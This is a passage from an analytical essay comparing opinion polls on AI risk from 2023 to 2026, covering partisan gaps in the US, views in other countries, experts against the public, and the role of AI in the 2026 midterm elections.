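In an older YouGov poll, from August 2025, 18 per cent of Republicans but only 12 per cent of Democrats picked AI as a likely cause of extinction. This doesn't show that Democrats were less worried about AI, because people could pick only three causes, and 56 per cent of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans. That left Democrats with fewer picks for AI.

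#### Was it social media?

A change of president explains at least part of the partisan split, so X can't be the whole cause. Joe Biden was president when Pew asked its question in 2024, and Donald Trump was president when it asked again. Democrats' confidence in the government fell and Republicans' rose, as usually happens when the presidency changes parties. A Democrat who trusted the government to restrain a dangerous technology in 2024 might reasonably have become more worried about the technology after losing that trust.

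Voters often take their lead from politicians they like, and Trump called the danger of AI a hoax in September. If conservatives had simply followed him, their concern should have fallen, but it stayed at about 44 per cent. However, it might have risen, as liberals' concern did, if he had said nothing.

Democrats had other reasons to turn against AI. AP-NORC found that the parties differed over whether limiting AI's environmental harm should be a government priority. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in AI companies rose from 59 to 65 per cent between 2024 and 2026, while the Republican share fell from 60 to 53. People who dislike the industry because of its data centres or its political allies may agree more readily with any criticism of it, including the claim that AI could kill everyone.

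Some of the change may also have occurred because the people who called themselves liberal in 2026 weren't all the same people who did so in 2023. Social media could still have contributed, since anger at AI companies spreads easily there. To show that it did, a researcher would have to compare heavy users with people of the same politics who hardly use it, and see whether the heavy users' views shifted further.

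It is also unclear when the partisan gap widened. In YouGov's poll from late May and early June 2026, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll in late September, the figures were 76 and 54. Many Republicans may have stopped wanting a slowdown once AI executives called for one and Trump attacked the idea. Part of the change may also be due to differences between the pollsters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a gap similar to AP-NORC's in September, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

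Critch and Krueger's warning has only partly come true, because Democrats and Republicans still largely agree on what to do. The Rutgers survey found that 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on the issue, with 23 per cent of adults trusting Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusting Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusting neither.

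### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, and in the median country 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited. The figure was about half in the United States and Italy, but only 16 per cent in South Korea. Someone who reads mostly American posts could easily overestimate how worried people are worldwide.

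In Britain, concern about extinction from AI rose quickly after ChatGPT came out. Since 2016, YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5 per cent in 2016 to about 17 per cent in 2023, and ten points of that rise came after February 2022. Nuclear war was still far more common, at 55 per cent. After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, so concern also rose outside the country where the argument started.

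### The public and the online camps

Most Americans want the tests, standards and slower pace that the more moderate safety advocates want, but they worry first about issues that critics of AI hype raise, such as jobs, privacy and the companies' behaviour, so they don't fit any of the camps on X. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The camp that wants AI built as fast as possible has the least public support, since only 2 per cent of respondents in Pew's poll and 8 per cent in AP-NORC's thought AI was moving too slowly.

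People who work in AI are much more hopeful about it than the public. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, found mainly through conference lists of authors and speakers. Fifty-six per cent of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Sixty-four per cent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39 per cent of the experts. But the two groups gave nearly the same answer on regulation, which people online often present as a dispute between frightened outsiders and experts who know better. More than half of each group worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI.

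The polls contradict several other online claims about public opinion, including the claim that hardly anyone outside a small circle takes extinction seriously. More than four in ten people were concerned even when YouGov asked its older, more cautiously worded question. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

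The opposite exaggeration is just as common. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most people believed that AI could destroy humanity. People can believe this without being terrified, and terrified people would not have ranked AI last of 13 issues in the same month.

Greater familiarity with AI has not made people calmer so far, although many AI researchers think the public's fears come from not understanding the technology. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 per cent of frequent users were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used it. Americans do know less about AI than they think. When the Rutgers researchers asked people to judge 12 statements about it, the average score was 48 per cent, about what guessing would give if every statement was either accurate or inaccurate. Daily users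 scored only 49 per cent, and 48 per cent of them were worried, compared with half of all adults.

Politicians and investors who oppose a slowdown often say that America must beat China. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, but slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. AP-NORC asked directly how important competing was, so its poll is better evidence on this point than the study by Moreira and colleagues, in which competition with authoritarian countries ranked low. But the poll doesn't show what people would choose if they believed that a slowdown would put China ahead.

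Executives who describe a future of abundance may also be misjudging their audience. Blue Rose found that 65 per cent of Americans rejected a world without work, while 20 per cent welcomed one. Teslo concludes that people are rejecting AI "gone right". That may be too strong, because "a world without work" could mean comfortable leisure or unemployment, and people who imagined losing their income would reject it. But 68 per cent also wanted humans to make all major decisions, which is harder to explain as a worry about money.

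In the dispute over whether AI can suffer, most people are probably closer to Pinker than to Alexander. Blue Rose found that 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI, and the suffering of AI systems came last among the 16 concerns that Clearer Thinking asked about. But someone could oppose legal rights for AI and still think it wrong to mistreat it, as many people do with animals.

### The November midterms

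According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, US candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, on utility bills that people blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. These are close to the worries people mention first in polls, so the candidates seem to have understood the public's concerns fairly well.

AI is unlikely to explain the size of the Democrats' victory. Six weeks before the election, voters trusted the two parties about equally on AI. Although 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, many of them probably disapproved of him on other subjects too. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the newsletter Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

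Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring safety rules did well. This is some evidence that industry money can't easily buy support for an unpopular position. But campaign groups choose whom to back, and any group that backed mostly Democrats would have done well that year, whatever it said about AI. Individual races also went both ways. Bores, one of the industry's main targets, lost his bid for Congress in New York.

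The results are even weaker evidence of public concern about extinction. A candidate who promised to restrain AI companies could have attracted both voters who feared superintelligence and voters who wanted lower electricity bills, and the vote count doesn't distinguish between them. Transformer still said that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would need President Trump's signature.
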